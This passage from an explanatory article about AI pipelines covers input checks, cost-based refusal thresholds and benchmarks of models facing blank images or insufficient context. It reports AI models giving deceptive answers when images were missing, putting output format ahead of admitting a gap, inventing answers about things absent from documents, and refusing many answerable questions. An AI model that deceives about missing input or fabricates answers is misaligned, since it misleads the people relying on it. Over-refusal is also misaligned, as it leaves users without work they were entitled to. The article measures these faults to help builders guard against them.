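False refusals of good images rose from 2.6% to an average of 14.8%, and ranged from 3.5% to 25.0% across runs that differed only in their random starting point. In one run of another model, InternVL3-8B, false refusals reached 44.3% and accuracy on good images fell from 52.9% to 35.9%. The researchers could reduce false refusals afterwards by making the first word of a refusal less probable, but this increased the number of bad images answered.

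The new questions were built the same way as the training questions, so the results may look better than they would on other questions. On MMStar, a separate benchmark, the rate still fell from 38.0% to 5.2% with almost no change in accuracy. A builder who uses a model only through a company's API usually can't retrain it this way and depends on the company to have done something similar.

### Instructions that compete with refusal

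OpenAI tested what its models do when an image is missing by removing every chart from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's earlier model o3 gave deceptive answers 87% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on tasks that were partly or entirely impossible, including requests with important content removed, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them.

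As with TIDE, GPT-5's large gain on missing images didn't bring an equally large gain on unanswerable questions in general. AbstentionBench contains questions that are underspecified, badly posed or impossible to answer. GPT-5 abstained on 53% of the questions where it should have, compared with 44% for o3.

Four months later, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported results of the missing-image test for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 under strict and lenient requirements for the form of the answer. The figures below are for the reasoning versions of the GPT-5 models.

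| Model | First version of the test | Strict output requirements | Lenient output requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 87% | | |
| GPT-5 | 9% | | |
| GPT-5.1 | | 34.3% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | | 88.8% | 54% |

The first column isn't directly comparable with the others because, according to OpenAI, the first test counts responses classified as deceptive, while the later one measures whether the model attempts an answer. The table shows a large change from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, but it doesn't show that GPT-5.1 was worse than GPT-5.

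OpenAI attributes part of this change to prompts with requirements such as "Only output an integer". A response containing only an integer has no room for a note that the chart is missing, and GPT-5.2 prioritized the required format over abstaining. This explains the 35-point difference between GPT-5.2's two results, but not why its rate was still 20 points higher than GPT-5.1's when the requirements were lenient.

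The strict requirements made almost no difference to GPT-5.1. A builder who tested a prompt containing "Only output an integer" on that model would have had no reason to remove the line. If the insurer's 200 blank claims a month followed the strict-requirement rates, upgrading from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 would raise the number of wrong letters from about 69 to about 178 a month, with no change to the prompt or code.

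The builder would not have learned of this problem from general measures of honesty either. In the same document, OpenAI reports that deception in ordinary ChatGPT use fell from 7.7% with GPT-5.1 to 1.6% with GPT-5.2. Most of these conversations presumably don't involve a missing chart and a demand for an integer, so a model can improve on average while getting much worse at a case that matters to one pipeline.

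OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that on health questions the model asks for much less context than GPT-5.2 and is weaker at asking when information may be missing. Miah and colleagues' poor result for GPT-5.4 is another reason not to assume that OpenAI has solved the problem.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists no test for missing images in its contents. It does include forecasts of misbehaviour, which OpenAI makes by having the new model write the last reply in past ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI forecasts about 30% fewer cases of misrepresented work than with GPT-5.5. But the forecasts exclude conversations with images or other media, so they can't show what the model does when an image fails to arrive.

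OpenAI's stated policy for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model since September 2026, is to fill in "routine gaps" from context and ask when the answer could change the outcome. If the user doesn't reply, the model proceeds on sensible assumptions where appropriate, but waits on consequential decisions. This may suit a person at a keyboard, but in an overnight pipeline nobody is there to reply, and whether the model asks about a missing page or makes an assumption depends on its own judgement of what is routine.

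### Formats with no place for "nothing found"

A required format can make refusal less likely or even impossible. Builders often need output that other software can read, so they give the model a schema, which lists the fields and the kind of value each may contain. The insurer's schema might require a date, a dollar amount, and a cause of damage chosen from fire, water and theft. Some tools enforce a schema while the model writes by ruling out any next word that would break it.

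Suppose a tool's schema requires a date, an amount and one of three causes. If the tool receives a blank page, the model still has to supply all three. It can't write that the page is blank, because that sentence would break the schema. The result passes validation because every field has the right type. The schema check, which is ordinary code, therefore guarantees an output even from a model that would otherwise have declined. The format needs a permitted value that means "nothing found".

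OpenAI's strict output requirements are a weaker version of this, because a model can disobey an instruction in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues asked for a birthday "if you know" but also required the reply to contain only a date in day-month form, which may have contributed to the wrong answers.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* reports a more controlled comparison, in which Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 44.7% of bad images without an instruction to answer directly and 89.9% with it. After TIDE training, those shares were 13.9% and 15.6%. Training can therefore make a model much less sensitive to a competing instruction, but it can't help when an enforced schema contains no valid way to decline.

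### What instructions and training achieve

An instruction to abstain can have a large effect. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, one such instruction lowered the rate at which Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered bad images from 44.7% to 7.0%, close to the 6.0% achieved by a full run of TIDE. The instruction takes a minute to write and needs no retraining. OpenAI's results for o3 and GPT-5 suggest that training can also greatly reduce such answers in a leading commercial model.

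The instruction's main drawback is false refusals. It raised the share of good images that the model declined from 1.6% to 38.0%, compared with 29.2% for the TIDE run. When a stricter prompt made the model first classify whether the image supported the question, it answered only 0.8% of the bad images but declined 71.4% of the good ones.

Whether such an instruction pays depends on how common bad inputs are. Suppose that the insurer's model had the same rates on claims as Qwen2.5-VL-7B had on images:

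| Prompt | Wrong letters | Readable claims declined | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention instruction | 89 | 157 | about $19,200 |
| Abstention instruction | 14 | 3,724 | about $22,400 |

The instruction prevents 75 wrong letters a month, but it sends so many readable claims to clerks that the total cost rises. It would save money if more than about 2.4% of claims were blank, rather than the example's 2%, or if a wrong letter cost somewhat more than $200. These rates come from one fairly small model and combine blank images with wrong ones, so a builder should measure both kinds of error on the model and documents in use.

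An instruction to refuse is most useful for faults that simple code can't detect, such as a readable claim that belongs to another customer. A character count is more dependable for detecting a blank page, because its result doesn't change when the insurer upgrades the model or adds a line to the prompt.

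## Setting the minimum input threshold

A character count catches a blank page, but the builder must decide what other checks to run and how strict to make them. Some checks have yes-or-no answers, such as whether a file opens. Others need a threshold, such as a minimum word count for a claim, which should depend on how much harm a wrong output and a refusal would each do.

### The order of the checks

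A pipeline should check presence first, then integrity, quantity and quality, and stop at the first failure.

| Check | Questions | A fault at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Is there a file? Does it hold anything besides white space and boilerplate? | A form with nothing filled in |
| Integrity | Does the file open? Is it complete? Is it an error page? | An upload that broke off after the first of three pages |
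| Quantity | Are there enough words, seconds of speech or records? | A claim that reads "Water damage, please call" |
| Quality | Is the scan legible? Can the step handle the language? Is the material recent enough? | A faint photocopy, or policy clauses that expired last year |

The order of the checks matters because a later measurement can be meaningless if the input would have failed an earlier check. Suppose the insurer's pipeline tries to fetch a claim from a storage service and receives a login-expired page instead. That page might contain 250 words of clear English, enough to pass the quantity and quality checks. An integrity check could catch it by looking for the claim number that appears on every genuine form.

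Stopping at the first failed check also gives the customer better advice. A blank page would also fail a legibility check, but a message about a faint scan would lead the customer to adjust the scanner when they only needed to turn the form over.

Boilerplate can make an empty input pass a simple word count. If the insurer's form has 120 words of printed headings and privacy notice, an unfilled copy still contains 120 words. The builder can extract the text of a blank form once, then subtract it from the text of every claim. For a PDF, the program has to confirm that the file exists and open it before it can finish the presence check.

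When a model extracts the text, the check has to measure the original page or recording. The share of dark pixels is a crude measure for a page. For a phone call, the program should count seconds of detected speech, since a ten-minute recording may be nearly all hold music.

Checking only for empty files can miss most of the unusable input. *Validation of an Automated Screening System for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes retinal photographs from 3,575 diabetic patients at ten primary healthcare centres. The researchers removed 55 patients (1.5%) for duplicate files and empty downloads. Among the rest, 11.6% of the images were too poor for anyone to assess the retina.

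### When acting costs less than refusing

Suppose that a wrong result costs E, a refusal costs R and a correct result costs nothing. If the chance of a correct result is p, acting costs (1 − p) × E on average, while refusing always costs R. Acting is cheaper when

(1 − p) × E < R

Dividing by E and rearranging gives

p > 1 − R/E

For the insurer, R is $5 and E is $200, which gives the same 97.5% threshold as before. If a refusal costs at least as much as an error, the threshold is zero or below, and the pipeline should never refuse.

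The rule comes from research on the "reject option", which lets a classifier decline hard cases. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described the best rule for rejecting cases and the relation between errors and rejections. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits that paper with the cost-based model.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) assigns a penalty of 1 to an error and c to a refusal, so the program should answer only when its chance of being right is above 1 − c. If c is 0.2, the threshold is 80%. The program doesn't need to know the exact chance, because it would answer at either 88% or 96%. Likewise, the insurer only has to establish whether a group of claims is above or below 97.5%.

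The formula treats every error as equally expensive. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* gives a more general version, in which the program refuses when its expected loss exceeds the cost of refusing. Suppose a letter has a 1% chance of wrongly denying a claim, which would cost $200, and a 4% chance of giving a wrong date, which would cost $20. The expected loss is $2.80, which is less than the cost of refusing, so the insurer should send the letter even though it has only a 95% chance of being free of errors.

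A correct result may also have a cost. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) allows a separate cost for each outcome. If a correct result costs C, the same derivation gives a threshold of (E − R)/(E − C). If the insurer spent $1 to print and post each correct letter, its threshold would rise only from 97.5% to 98.0%.

A mistake in R can matter more. The insurer's $5 covers a clerk's time but not the losses from customers who give up when their claim stalls. If one refused customer in 50 abandoned a valid claim, and each abandoned claim eventually cost the insurer $300 in complaints and lost business, the average refusal would cost $11 and the threshold would fall to 94.5%.

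### Finding the threshold from past cases

The rule depends on an accurate estimate of p. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) notes that such probabilities are difficult to estimate, especially with deep neural networks, which include language models. According to *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, Chow's rule no longer gives the best balance of errors and rejections when the probabilities are wrong.

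The insurer can avoid relying on the model's own confidence by measuring results. It runs past claims through the pipeline, has clerks mark each letter right or wrong, and groups the letters by the length of the claim. These invented figures show what it might find:

| Words in the claim | Letters correct | Expected cost of a letter | Cost of a refusal | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 40% | $120 | $5 | Refuse |
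| 50–199 | 93% | $14 | $5 | Refuse |
| 200–400 | 98% | $4 | $5 | Send the letter |

The threshold is therefore 200 words. At 93% accuracy, the seven wrong letters in every hundred claims cost $1,400, while refusing all hundred costs $500.

Suppose that in one month, 300 of the insurer's 9,800 readable claims have fewer than 50 words, 1,500 have 50–199 and 8,000 have 200–400. This comparison counts wrong letters for readable claims, whereas the earlier ones counted them only for blank claims.

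| Minimum length | Claims refused | Wrong letters | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 445 | $89,000 |
| 50 words | 300 | 265 | $54,500 |
| 200 words | 1,800 | 160 | $41,000 |
| Refuse every claim | 9,800 | 0 | $49,000 |

At the cheapest setting, 84% of refusals are false: the pipeline would have written a correct letter for 1,515 of the 1,800 claims it refuses. A high share of false refusals is normal when an error costs 40 times as much as a refusal. A manager who saw only the 84% might lower the minimum to 50 words, which would cost the insurer another $13,500 a month.

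Wide bands make the cut-off look sharper than it is. A claim of 190 words is probably almost as safe as one of 210. Narrower bands would place the threshold more accurately, though each would need its own sample of marked letters. The data also stop at 400 words, so the insurer has no evidence about how well the pipeline handles a 3,000-word claim. The check therefore needs a maximum as well as a minimum.

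### Why 98 out of 100 is too few

If the 98% came from 100 marked letters, it doesn't show that the true rate is above 97.5%. A pipeline with a true rate of 95% would get 98 or more right in about 12% of such samples. Its letters would cost $10 each on average, twice as much as refusing. The 95% confidence interval for 98 out of 100 runs from about 93% to 99.8%, so the expected cost of a letter could be from about $0.50 to $14.

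Even a perfect score on 100 letters would leave some doubt, because a pipeline that is right 97.5% of the time has about an 8% chance of getting them all right. If the measured rate stayed at 98%, the insurer would need roughly 2,700 marked letters to be 95% confident that the true rate is above 97.5%.

However, a hundred letters would be enough to rule out the middle band, claims of 50–199 words. If the pipeline's true accuracy on these claims were 97.5%, it would get 93 or fewer of the hundred right only about 1% of the time.

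The insurer can collect the larger sample by letting the pipeline draft letters for the longer claims while clerks still decide every case. If handling a claim this way still costs $5, the insurer gives up only $2,700 by waiting when the true rate is 98%, a saving of $1 on each of 2,700 claims. Sending the letters straight away would lose $5 a claim, or $40,000 a month, if the true rate were 95%.

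### What a word count misses

If a customer uploads a 350-word car-hire agreement by mistake, it passes the 200-word minimum. Another customer writes: "A pipe burst in my kitchen on 3 May and ruined the floor. The plumber's invoice for $640 is attached." That may be everything a clerk needs, but the pipeline refuses it because it is only 20 words long.

Length is only a stand-in for the information a claim contains. The 98% is an average over the claims in the calibration data, and it holds only while new claims resemble them. If more customers start uploading the wrong document, accuracy will fall without any change in the word counts.

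Hendrickx and colleagues use the term "separated rejector" for a filter that runs before the model and shares no information with it. It works with any model, can be added to an existing one and avoids running the model on rejected cases. It also makes the reason for a refusal clear. But it often rejects less accurately, because it can't always use the model's mistakes to decide what to reject. According to their survey, builders typically use such filters only for inputs unlike the training data. A filter that checks only length could miss a claim that lists both a burst pipe and a flood as the cause of damage, since such a claim may be ambiguous however long it is.

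A dependent rejector also uses the model's output, so it can catch some ambiguous cases, but its accuracy depends on how well it measures confidence. An integrated rejector is a single model that learns both to answer and to decline, as the TIDE-trained models do. The insurer could keep the word count as a low-compute first filter and add a separate check that the document is relevant and sufficient.

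### Different thresholds for different steps

Steps in the same product can need very different amounts of text. Turnitin, which universities use to check students' work, has a similarity check that looks for text matching other sources. Southern Cross University's *Turnitin submission limitations and file types* gives a minimum of 20 words for this check. Turnitin's *File requirements for an AI writing report* sets a minimum of 300 words of prose for a report on whether AI wrote the text. A copied sentence can be recognisable by itself, but judging writing style takes a longer sample.

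The insurer should likewise apply its 200-word minimum to the decision letter but not to the upload step, which needs little more than a name and a date to record a claim.

Thresholds should also vary with the consequences. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* describes a version of Chow's rule in which the costs of refusing and of making an error can both differ from case to case. The table below uses invented costs and assumes that the pipeline is equally accurate on every kind of letter.

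| Letter | Cost if wrong | Cost of refusing | Chance needed | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for more details | $8 | $5 | 37.5% | Any claim that isn't blank |
| Decision on a small claim | $50 | $5 | 90% | 50 words |
| Ordinary decision | $200 | $5 | 97.5% | 200 words |
| Decision on an emergency repair | $200 | $40 | 80% | 50 words |
| Rejection of a claim for a destroyed home | $2,000 | $5 | 99.75% | None is long enough |

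The threshold for emergency repairs is low because waiting is expensive, so the rule lets through claims of 50–199 words despite their 7% error rate. Before accepting that many errors, the insurer should check whether it can make refusal cheaper. If a fast queue for emergencies cut the cost of refusing to $10, the threshold would rise to 95% and claims of that length would go to a clerk.

### Minimums in current products

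Turnitin's AI detector originally required at least 150 words. THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023) reports that the company raised the minimum to 300 because the detector is more accurate on longer texts. At the same time, Turnitin began putting an asterisk beside scores below 20%, where false positives are more common. The minimum prevents shorter texts from being scored at all, while the asterisk is only a warning that a teacher can ignore.

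Turnitin also sets a maximum of 30,000 words and limits the file's size, type and language. When a file doesn't meet the requirements, Turnitin shows the message "AI writing detection unavailable", according to the University of Melbourne's *Turnitin* guide. The guide lists a maximum of 15,000 words, possibly because the limit has changed since it was written. A builder who copies a vendor's limit into a pipeline should recheck it periodically.

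Amazon Connect, Amazon's call-centre software, has a much lower minimum for its AI summaries. AWS's *View generative AI-powered post-contact summaries in Amazon Connect* gives it as one utterance from each participant in a call, or one message from each in a chat. An exchange of hellos would meet that minimum, but a caller's detailed explanation of a problem would not if nobody replied. The software does at least record why a summary is missing. AWS's *PostContactSummary* lists separate failure codes for too little conversation and for reaching the limit on simultaneous jobs.

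Zoom's meeting summaries can fail with a message about an "insufficient transcript". *Meeting Summary was not generated due to insufficient transcript* (2026), a reply by a Zoom employee on the company's forum, gives no minimum number of words or minutes. It lists possible causes including poor audio, a short meeting, a transcription setting that is turned off, and a processing delay after which the summary may still arrive. These causes need different responses, and a pipeline that checked separately whether the transcript was present, intact and long enough could show the host which cause applied.

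In March 2026, a customer wrote on a forum page with the same title (2024) that Zoom had produced a "very robust, full transcript" of a meeting but no summary. This looks like a false refusal, though one complaint can't show how often such refusals happen or whether the length check caused this one.

None of these numbers is a good default for another pipeline. Turnitin's 300-word minimum depends on how its detector performs, and a letter-writing model might need far more or far less text.

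### What refusals cost at Thai eye clinics

Google's test of an eye-screening system in Thailand shows how much trouble refusals can cause when nobody has planned for them. The system examined photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness if doctors don't catch it early. It wasn't a language model, but it used a minimum quality threshold in the same way. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that used the system.

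*Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in MIT Technology Review, explains why Thailand wanted Google's system. The country had about 4.5 million patients and 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures away, and results could take ten weeks. The system could in principle return a result in less than ten minutes, with more than 90% accuracy.

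To protect that accuracy, the system rejected images below a certain quality. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of their images. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. The nurses were frustrated, especially when they thought an image showed a healthy eye, and some spent time retaking or editing photographs. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* adds that each upload took 60 to 90 seconds, which made retakes slow.

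These reports don't show that the threshold was too strict. Beede and colleagues describe a tension between the system's quality thresholds and the images that clinics with limited resources could produce, but many of the rejected images may have been unreadable. Treating those images as healthy would also have been dangerous. *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* reports that clinics typically refer patients with ungradable images because half of these patients have significant eye disease.

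Google instead made refusals less harmful to patients. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, says that the team stopped automatically referring patients whose images the system couldn't grade. Eye specialists first reviewed the image alongside the patient's medical records, which spared some patients unnecessary travel, missed work and anxiety. Under the cost rule, this reduction in harm is a reason to keep a strict threshold.

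A system that refuses many inputs can still be worth using. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) tested a deep-learning system at nine Thai sites. The system identified 91.4% of cases that threatened a patient's vision, compared with 84.8% for the regional specialists who also read every image. Of the 7,651 patients, 31.5% got a referral, but that figure includes referrals for eye disease, low vision and ungradable images, so it doesn't show how many came from refusals.

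People also disagree about which images are good enough to grade. In *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers*, the share of images that individual readers called ungradable ranged from 3% to 27%. A builder who has staff label scans as "legible" or "illegible" should therefore have several people label the same sample before basing a threshold on their labels.

Better input can reduce refusals without allowing more errors. In a study reported by MDedge, a medical news service, 42.5% of retinal photographs from primary care were ungradable, compared with 14.5% from specialty clinics. Medical assistants took the photographs in primary care, while the specialty clinics used a trained photographer. Other differences between the clinics may have contributed, but the gap suggests that a builder should look at how people capture the input before lowering the threshold.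 The insurer's form could have separate boxes for the date, cause and cost of the damage, and its app could warn customers about a blank or blurred page before they send it.

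## Checking whether the input can support an answer

An insurance claim can be legible, untruncated and 350 words long and still leave out the fact that decides it. Suppose a customer describes a burst pipe in detail but doesn't say when it burst, and the policy covers damage only from 1 March. A word count can't detect the missing date, so the pipeline has to compare the question with the material, which usually requires a model.

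### What counts as sufficient

Most research on this problem concerns retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection of documents for passages related to a question and adds them to the prompt so the model can use them to answer. These passages may be about the question's subject without answering it.

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call the passages supplied with a question sufficient if they contain all the information needed for a definite answer. Formally, there must be some answer that is plausible given the passages, meaning an answer of the right kind, such as a place for a question about a birthplace. The answer doesn't have to be true, so a document with the wrong date in it can still be sufficient.

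Their example is the question "What country does Ali live in?" with the context "Ali lives in Paris". The context is insufficient because Ali might live in Paris, Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend makes it sufficient, since no train runs from Texas to France.

The definition lets a model combine up to four facts but not invent a link between them. If Bob's mother was born in New York, that doesn't settle where Bob was born. Contradictory passages are also insufficient unless something in them resolves the conflict. A pipeline can apply the definition to live requests because nobody has to know the correct answer in advance.

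This definition is strict. Most people would assume that Ali lives in France, and they would usually be right. A builder who adopts the definition unchanged should expect some false refusals in cases like this, so the instructions for the check should list the assumptions the pipeline may make.

### How well a model can judge sufficiency

Joren and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the definition and one worked example, then had it label 115 question-context pairs that people had already labelled. They deliberately made the pairs hard, for instance by including passages that named the right person but didn't answer the question. The model's labels matched the human ones in 93% of cases, or 87% without the worked example.

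The reported precision and recall imply that the model passed four of the 53 insufficient contexts and rejected four of the 62 sufficient ones. With only 115 cases, the true accuracy could be between about 87% and 96%.

These questions all had short answers, whereas a decision letter depends on several questions, such as whether the policy was in force, whether it covers the cause, and how much the repair cost. A builder could have the judge check each question separately. If each verdict were right 93% of the time and the errors were independent, all three would be right only about 80% of the time.

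### Correct answers from insufficient material

Stopping whenever the judge finds the context insufficient would discard many correct answers. Joren and colleagues found that leading models of 2024 still answered 35–62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient.

Some of the correct answers came from the model's training. In one case, the passages listed the actresses in a film, but the model had to supply the role one of them had played in a television series. Others were probably lucky guesses, since a guess at a yes-or-no question is right half the time. In some cases, the judge wrongly labelled the context insufficient, or the grading model wrongly marked an answer as correct.

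Whether the loss matters depends on the cost rule. Even at 62% accuracy, each of the insurer's letters would cost an expected $76 in errors, compared with $5 for a refusal, so the system should refuse. For a company's internal search tool, suppose a wrong answer wastes $2 of an employee's time and a refusal wastes $1. At 62% accuracy, an answer costs 76 cents on average, so the tool should answer, but at 35% an answer costs $1.30 and the tool should refuse.

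The cost rule can miss another reason to stop. A claims letter that relies on a fact nobody supplied will be hard to defend if the customer appeals, even if the letter happens to be right.

Sufficient context doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. Joren and colleagues found that when models with sufficient context failed to answer correctly, they usually gave a wrong answer rather than abstaining. Supplying passages also made models abstain less often. Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question without passages and on 18.6% with them, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%. The researchers suggest that the presence of any context may make a model more confident.

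### Combining sufficiency with confidence

Joren and colleagues combine the judge's verdict with the model's own confidence to keep more of the correct answers. They fit a logistic regression, a simple statistical formula that turns several signals into a probability, to past answers they had marked right or wrong. Ordinary code then withholds any answer whose resulting score is below a threshold.

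For example, an invented fit might be:

log-odds of a correct answer = −3 + 2 × S + 5 × confidence

S is 1 if the judge finds the context sufficient and 0 if not. The log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the chance that the answer is correct.

| Context | Model's confidence | Estimated chance of being correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 90% | 97% |
| Sufficient | 60% | 88% |
| Insufficient | 90% | 82% |
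| Insufficient | 60% | 50% |

A pipeline with an 80% threshold would withhold only the answer in the last row. A hard stop on insufficient input would also withhold the one with an 82% chance. The insurer's 97.5% threshold would withhold all four, so this method would help the insurer only if some answers scored higher.

To obtain the confidence figure, Joren and colleagues asked commercial models for their two most likely answers and a probability for each. With open models, they sampled 20 answers to each question and then repeatedly asked the model whether an answer was correct, which would be slow and expensive in a live pipeline.

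Among the questions that Gemini, GPT and Gemma answered, the method raised the share answered correctly by 2–10%. The gain varied by dataset. On HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, it was over 10% for Gemma 27B at the strictest settings and over 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro when it answered about 70% of questions. On Musique, where answers require several facts, Gemma was right only 18.4% of the time, and the fitted formula gave no weight to the sufficiency verdict. A builder therefore has to fit the formula to the pipeline's own cases and check whether the judge's verdict improves the results.

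The researchers also tried training smaller models to abstain by changing a fifth of the training answers to "I don't know". When they changed the answers to Musique questions with insufficient context, Llama 3.1 8B gave more correct answers than before training, but it abstained less (38.8%, down from 53.6%) and gave more wrong answers (36.2%, up from 26.8%). Keeping the decision to abstain in a separate step avoids this side effect and lets the builder change the threshold without retraining.

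### Passages with a planted flaw

Joren and colleagues tested models that are now old. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested more than 30 models, though these also date from 2025 or earlier. Their paper, *RefusalBench*, starts with questions that leading models could already answer from the documents supplied, then introduces a flaw into the question or the documents, so a failure on the altered version probably comes from the flaw.

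Language models made the changes by following 176 written recipes. One recipe turns "When did the East India Company take control of India?" into a question about "the company" and adds a sentence about the Dutch East India Company to the passage. Each flaw comes in three strengths. A model should answer despite the mildest and refuse at the other two. Four models checked every altered case, and a case stayed in the set only if all four approved it. A human expert then accepted 93.1% of a sample of the single-document cases and 88.3% of a sample of the multi-document ones.

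Claude Sonnet 4 had the best refusal accuracy with one document, at 73.0%, but scored only 36.1% with several. DeepSeek-R1 had the best accuracy with several documents, at 47.4%. A refusal counted as correct only if the model also gave the right reason from a list of codes, so the error rates implied by these figures overstate how often models answered when they should have refused. The averages below show how often that happened.

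| Flaw | Example | Answered anyway, one document | Answered anyway, several documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "The company" could be either of two | 50.1% | 32.4% |
| Contradiction | Revenue is both $10 million and $12 million | 12.3% | 44.2% |
| Missing information | The chief executive's name is absent | 11.5% | 56.9% |
| False premise | The question concerns a "Mars division" that doesn't exist | 4.3% | 11.9% |
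| Wrong level of detail | A city's average income, from two salaries | 5.7% | 52.8% |
| Request for an opinion | Which painting is more beautiful, from their sizes | 9.5% | 33.3% |

Refusal accuracy fell below 50% on multi-document tasks for two reasons. Models answered much more often despite most of the flaws, and about five times as often when information was missing. When they did refuse, they often gave the wrong reason, usually that information was missing. Faulty test cases may also explain part of the drop, since the expert rejected more than a tenth of the multi-document sample.

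Muhamed and colleagues found that irrelevant passages could make a model misread the relevant ones. In one case, a passage about a "charging foul" in sport interfered with a question about credit charges. The task is harder with multiple documents, as in an insurer's pipeline that retrieves five policy clauses for every claim.

Models also refused answerable questions, on average 34.3% of the time with one document and 45.9% with several. These questions contained mild flaws, so the rates for ordinary questions may be lower. In the single-document test, GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but it refused more than 60% of those it should have answered. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 up to 4,096 tokens of extra reasoning improved its refusal accuracy by less than one percentage point.

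When models in the study were asked how sure they were, they gave the highest possible confidence in more than 73% of responses, although they were right only 40–69% of the time. A score that is usually at its maximum does little to separate right answers from wrong ones, so a formula that combines it with sufficiency gains little from it.

### Questions about things the documents never mention

How often models invent an answer depends heavily on the model and the amount of text. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026), who works for the AI vendor Kamiwaza AI, tested 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He filled a database with invented facts and used templates to turn it into documents. Because he knew what the documents contained, code could mark the answers without a model judge. Some questions were about people or things that appeared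 nowhere, or details that a particular document left out, so any specific answer was an invention.

| Length of the documents | Models tested | Lowest invention rate | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 35 | 1.19% (GLM 4.5) | 5–7% is typical of the best models, about 25% of the median model |
| 128,000 tokens | 26 | 3.19% (GLM 4.5) | Five models stayed below 10% |
| 200,000 tokens | 11 | 10.25% (Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B) | GLM 4.6 reached 69.53%, from 7.04% at 32,000 tokens |

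If 200 questions a month had no answer in the documents, the best model at the shortest length would invent about two answers and the median model about 50. The real numbers could be higher, because Roig reports each model's lowest rate of invented answers across the temperatures (a setting that controls randomness) and hardware he tested. He tested no closed commercial models, and GLM 4.5 is missing from the longest test, so these results don't show what the best current model would do with 200,000 tokens.

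A model that is good at finding facts can still invent answers. At 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered about 90% of the questions whose answer was in a single document, but invented answers to 53% of the questions that had no answer. Testing only answerable questions would miss this problem. Setting the temperature to zero, a common precaution, gave the lowest rate of invented answers in only 47% of the combinations of model, length and hardware.

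These results are also a reason not to send the model every available page in the hope that the answer is somewhere in them. Joren and colleagues found that increasing the context from 6,000 to 10,000 tokens had almost no effect on how often it was sufficient, and in Roig's tests longer documents made most models invent more.

### Comparing a picture with the question

Pictures require a different check because a sharp photograph can still be irrelevant to the question. Miah and colleagues developed a detector that compares the picture with the question before the pipeline releases an answer. It uses CLIP, a model that converts pictures and text into lists of numbers, so that a picture and a matching description get similar lists.

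A simple pixel test first removes blank pictures and visual noise. CLIP then divides the picture into small patches and processes them in a series of layers. At each layer, the detector finds the ten patches most similar to the question and averages their similarity. If the picture is relevant, this average should rise in the later layers. The final score gives 50% weight to the whole picture's similarity to the question, 25% to the patches' average similarity in the later layers, and 25% to two measures of how much that average rose. The pipeline doesn't send pictures with low scores to the model that answers.

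The detector cut the mirage rate from 57.3–75.0% to 7.5%, and it classified pictures as relevant, unrelated or blank with 83.5% accuracy. The mirage rate is again a share of all pictures, including relevant ones, so the detector still let through 10% of the unrelated and blank ones.

The two figures also give an upper limit on its false refusals. It misclassified 16.5% of all pictures. Bad pictures that it passed made up 7.5% of the total, and the other 9% were good pictures that it rejected, or unrelated and blank pictures that it confused with each other. Good pictures made up a quarter of the total, so it rejected at most 36% of them. The true figure is probably not far below that, since Miah and colleagues say most errors were confusions between relevant and unrelated pictures. A clinic that sent a third of its usable images back to staff would soon frustrate them, as happened with the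 Thai nurses.

A version that also asks the answering model to classify the picture did better. Its best result was a 6.4% mirage rate with 88.4% accuracy, which by the same arithmetic means it rejected at most 21% of good pictures. In strong models, asking for the classification without using any other detector cut the share of bad pictures accepted from 76% to 15% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 97% to 24% for GPT-5.4. Gemma3-4B, a much smaller model, still accepted 81%.

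The detector fails when another patient's chest X-ray replaces the right one, a mix-up that could do serious harm. When the wrong image came from the same collection as the right one, the detector's score distinguished them no better than chance. The two X-rays look much alike, and both suit a question about lungs. Comparing the patient number stored with the image against the number on the request is a better check and needs no model.

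Checking whether a model gives consistent answers is a poor substitute for checking the input, because the model can invent the same detail, such as a kidney, every time. Miah and colleagues sampled 11 answers per question and measured how much the answers differed in meaning, but this detected bad pictures only slightly better than chance.

The detector's calculations took about 0.17 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for the model's answer, so a pipeline that runs the detector first also saves time on every picture it rejects.

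### Judges that approve a blank

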